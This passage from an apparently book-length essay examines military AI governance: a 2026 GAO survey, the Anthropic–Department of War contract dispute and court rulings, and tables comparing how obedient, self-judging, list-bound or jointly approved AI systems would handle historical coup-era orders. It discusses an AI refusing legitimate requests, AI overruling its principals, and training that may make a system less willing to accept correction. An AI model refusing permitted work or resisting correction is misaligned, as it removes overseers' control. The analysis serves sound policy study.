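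Human Rights Watch (2023) called the wording a missed opportunity because the new directive repeated the ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version. Breaking Defense reported that the directive bans no particular weapon. It also applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that drafts orders or sorts surveillance data, even though such software would be very useful to a usurper.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The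 office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are a small sample.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants by October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

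### Anthropic against the defence department

A dispute that began in late 2025 led to a lawsuit over these questions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. Its contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

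In the autumn the department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it change suppliers.

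Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but that he had other suppliers, who would never have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump wrote that he would never let such a company dictate how the military fights and wins wars, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put the government's principle more calmly, saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

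Despite the similar wording, "all lawful uses" differs greatly from law-following AI. Under the department's contract, officials would decide what the law allows and the software would comply. In O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the software would refuse if officials were wrong about the law. Anthropic's limits differed from both, because it wanted to rule out some uses that might well be lawful.

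In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms. The majority thought the fear reasonable and held that a supplier need not be malicious to be a risk. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain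 Under FASCSA*, the majority also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access afterwards.

There is little evidence of actual refusals. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations, which seems to conflict with the department's account. But the worry is reasonable, since a commander has to know whether his equipment will work.

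Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

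### Four systems and four orders

Suppose reliable AI systems had been doing the soldiers' work in four cases from earlier chapters. The table gives a rough guess at what each kind of system would have done.

| Order | Obeys whoever holds the controls | Decides for itself what the constitution requires | Refuses only a short list of flagrant crimes | Needs approval from several authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
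| Chile, 1973: commanders order an attack on the president | Attacks | Could take either side, since the Chamber of Deputies had accused him of breaking the constitution | Refuses, if the list includes overthrowing a government | Refuses, unless the commanders control enough of the authorities |
| Beijing, 1989: leaders order troops to clear protesters by force | Fires | Probably refuses | Refuses to fire on peaceful people | Fires, because the party controls every authority |
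| Germany, 1945: Hitler orders the destruction of the country's infrastructure | Destroys it | Might refuse | Refuses only if the list covers this | Destroys it, because Hitler controls every authority |
| Los Angeles, 2025: the president takes over the National Guard against the governor's wishes | Deploys | Picks a side before the courts have ruled | Deploys | Waits, if the governor or a court has to approve |

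An AI system that always obeys does not protect anyone from the person controlling it, whether that is a lawful president, a usurper or someone who has stolen the password. Its one real advantage is that an elected government can rely on it completely.

A system that decides for itself would have done better in Beijing, but it distinguishes between the state and the government of the day, which Finer thought dangerous in generals. In Chile it would have had to judge the question that divided the country. A usurper could also deceive it, for example with false reports that the president had suspended elections. And training a system to overrule people when it is sure they are wrong may make it less willing to accept correction of its own mistakes.

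Defenders of refusal can reply that declining an order is not the same as taking power. General Xu Qinxian gained no power by refusing to lead his troops into Beijing. The generals Finer considered dangerous went further and imposed their own choice of government. A system that may decline orders but may never attack, deceive or lock out its superiors can do much less harm.

Xu acted alone, though. The cavalry officers at the Curragh also only offered to resign, but because they did so together, they limited what the government could do. If one model did most of an army's work, its refusal would be a veto, held in effect by whoever trained it. Hegseth's complaint is strong in that situation. It is weaker while the department can switch to another supplier or use its own soldiers, so keeping those alternatives makes refusal safer as well as coups harder.

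### Courts, joint approval and short lists

The system could follow the courts' rulings on what the law means. It would then need a reliable way to check that a judge's order is genuine, but not a theory of the constitution. However, the appeals court took sixteen months to rule on the National Guard in Los Angeles, and the two courts in Anthropic's case reached opposite results within a month, under different laws but on much the same facts. The system would need to know what to do until a court rules, and which court to follow when they disagree. A ruler who has packed the courts would also get the rulings he wants.

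Another answer is to require approval from more than one authority. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent authorities each approve 10 per cent of improper orders and block 5 per cent of proper ones.

| Rule | Improper order goes ahead | Proper order gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | 10% | 5% |
| Any two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |

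Requiring two out of three to agree looks best because it reduces both kinds of mistake. The gain disappears if one person appoints all three, as in the Beijing case. American nuclear forces show another limit. At least two officers must act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order a launch.

An army could not have three authorities approve every shot. Joint approval is more practical for decisions that allow some delay, such as whether to use armed systems inside the country or change whose commands they accept. A usurper would also most need to control those decisions.

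A short list of orders to refuse requires the least judgement from the system, and it is close to the law on manifestly unlawful orders. If a system received 100,000 orders a year, ten of them flagrantly criminal, an instruction to refuse anything unconstitutional might lead it to refuse nine of the ten, but also 1 per cent of the lawful orders, or about 1,000. With a short list, it might refuse only six of the criminal orders and about ten lawful ones. A commander could tolerate ten wrongful refusals a year much more easily than 1,000. But the system would help to commit four crimes, and perhaps more once plotters had studied the list and learned to word their orders around it.

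Who writes the list also matters. Hegseth's objection to a company's veto would be weaker against limits that a legislature had passed and published, and the legislature could revise them openly. Even then, anyone who can retrain the model could delete an entry, so any change to the list would also need joint approval.
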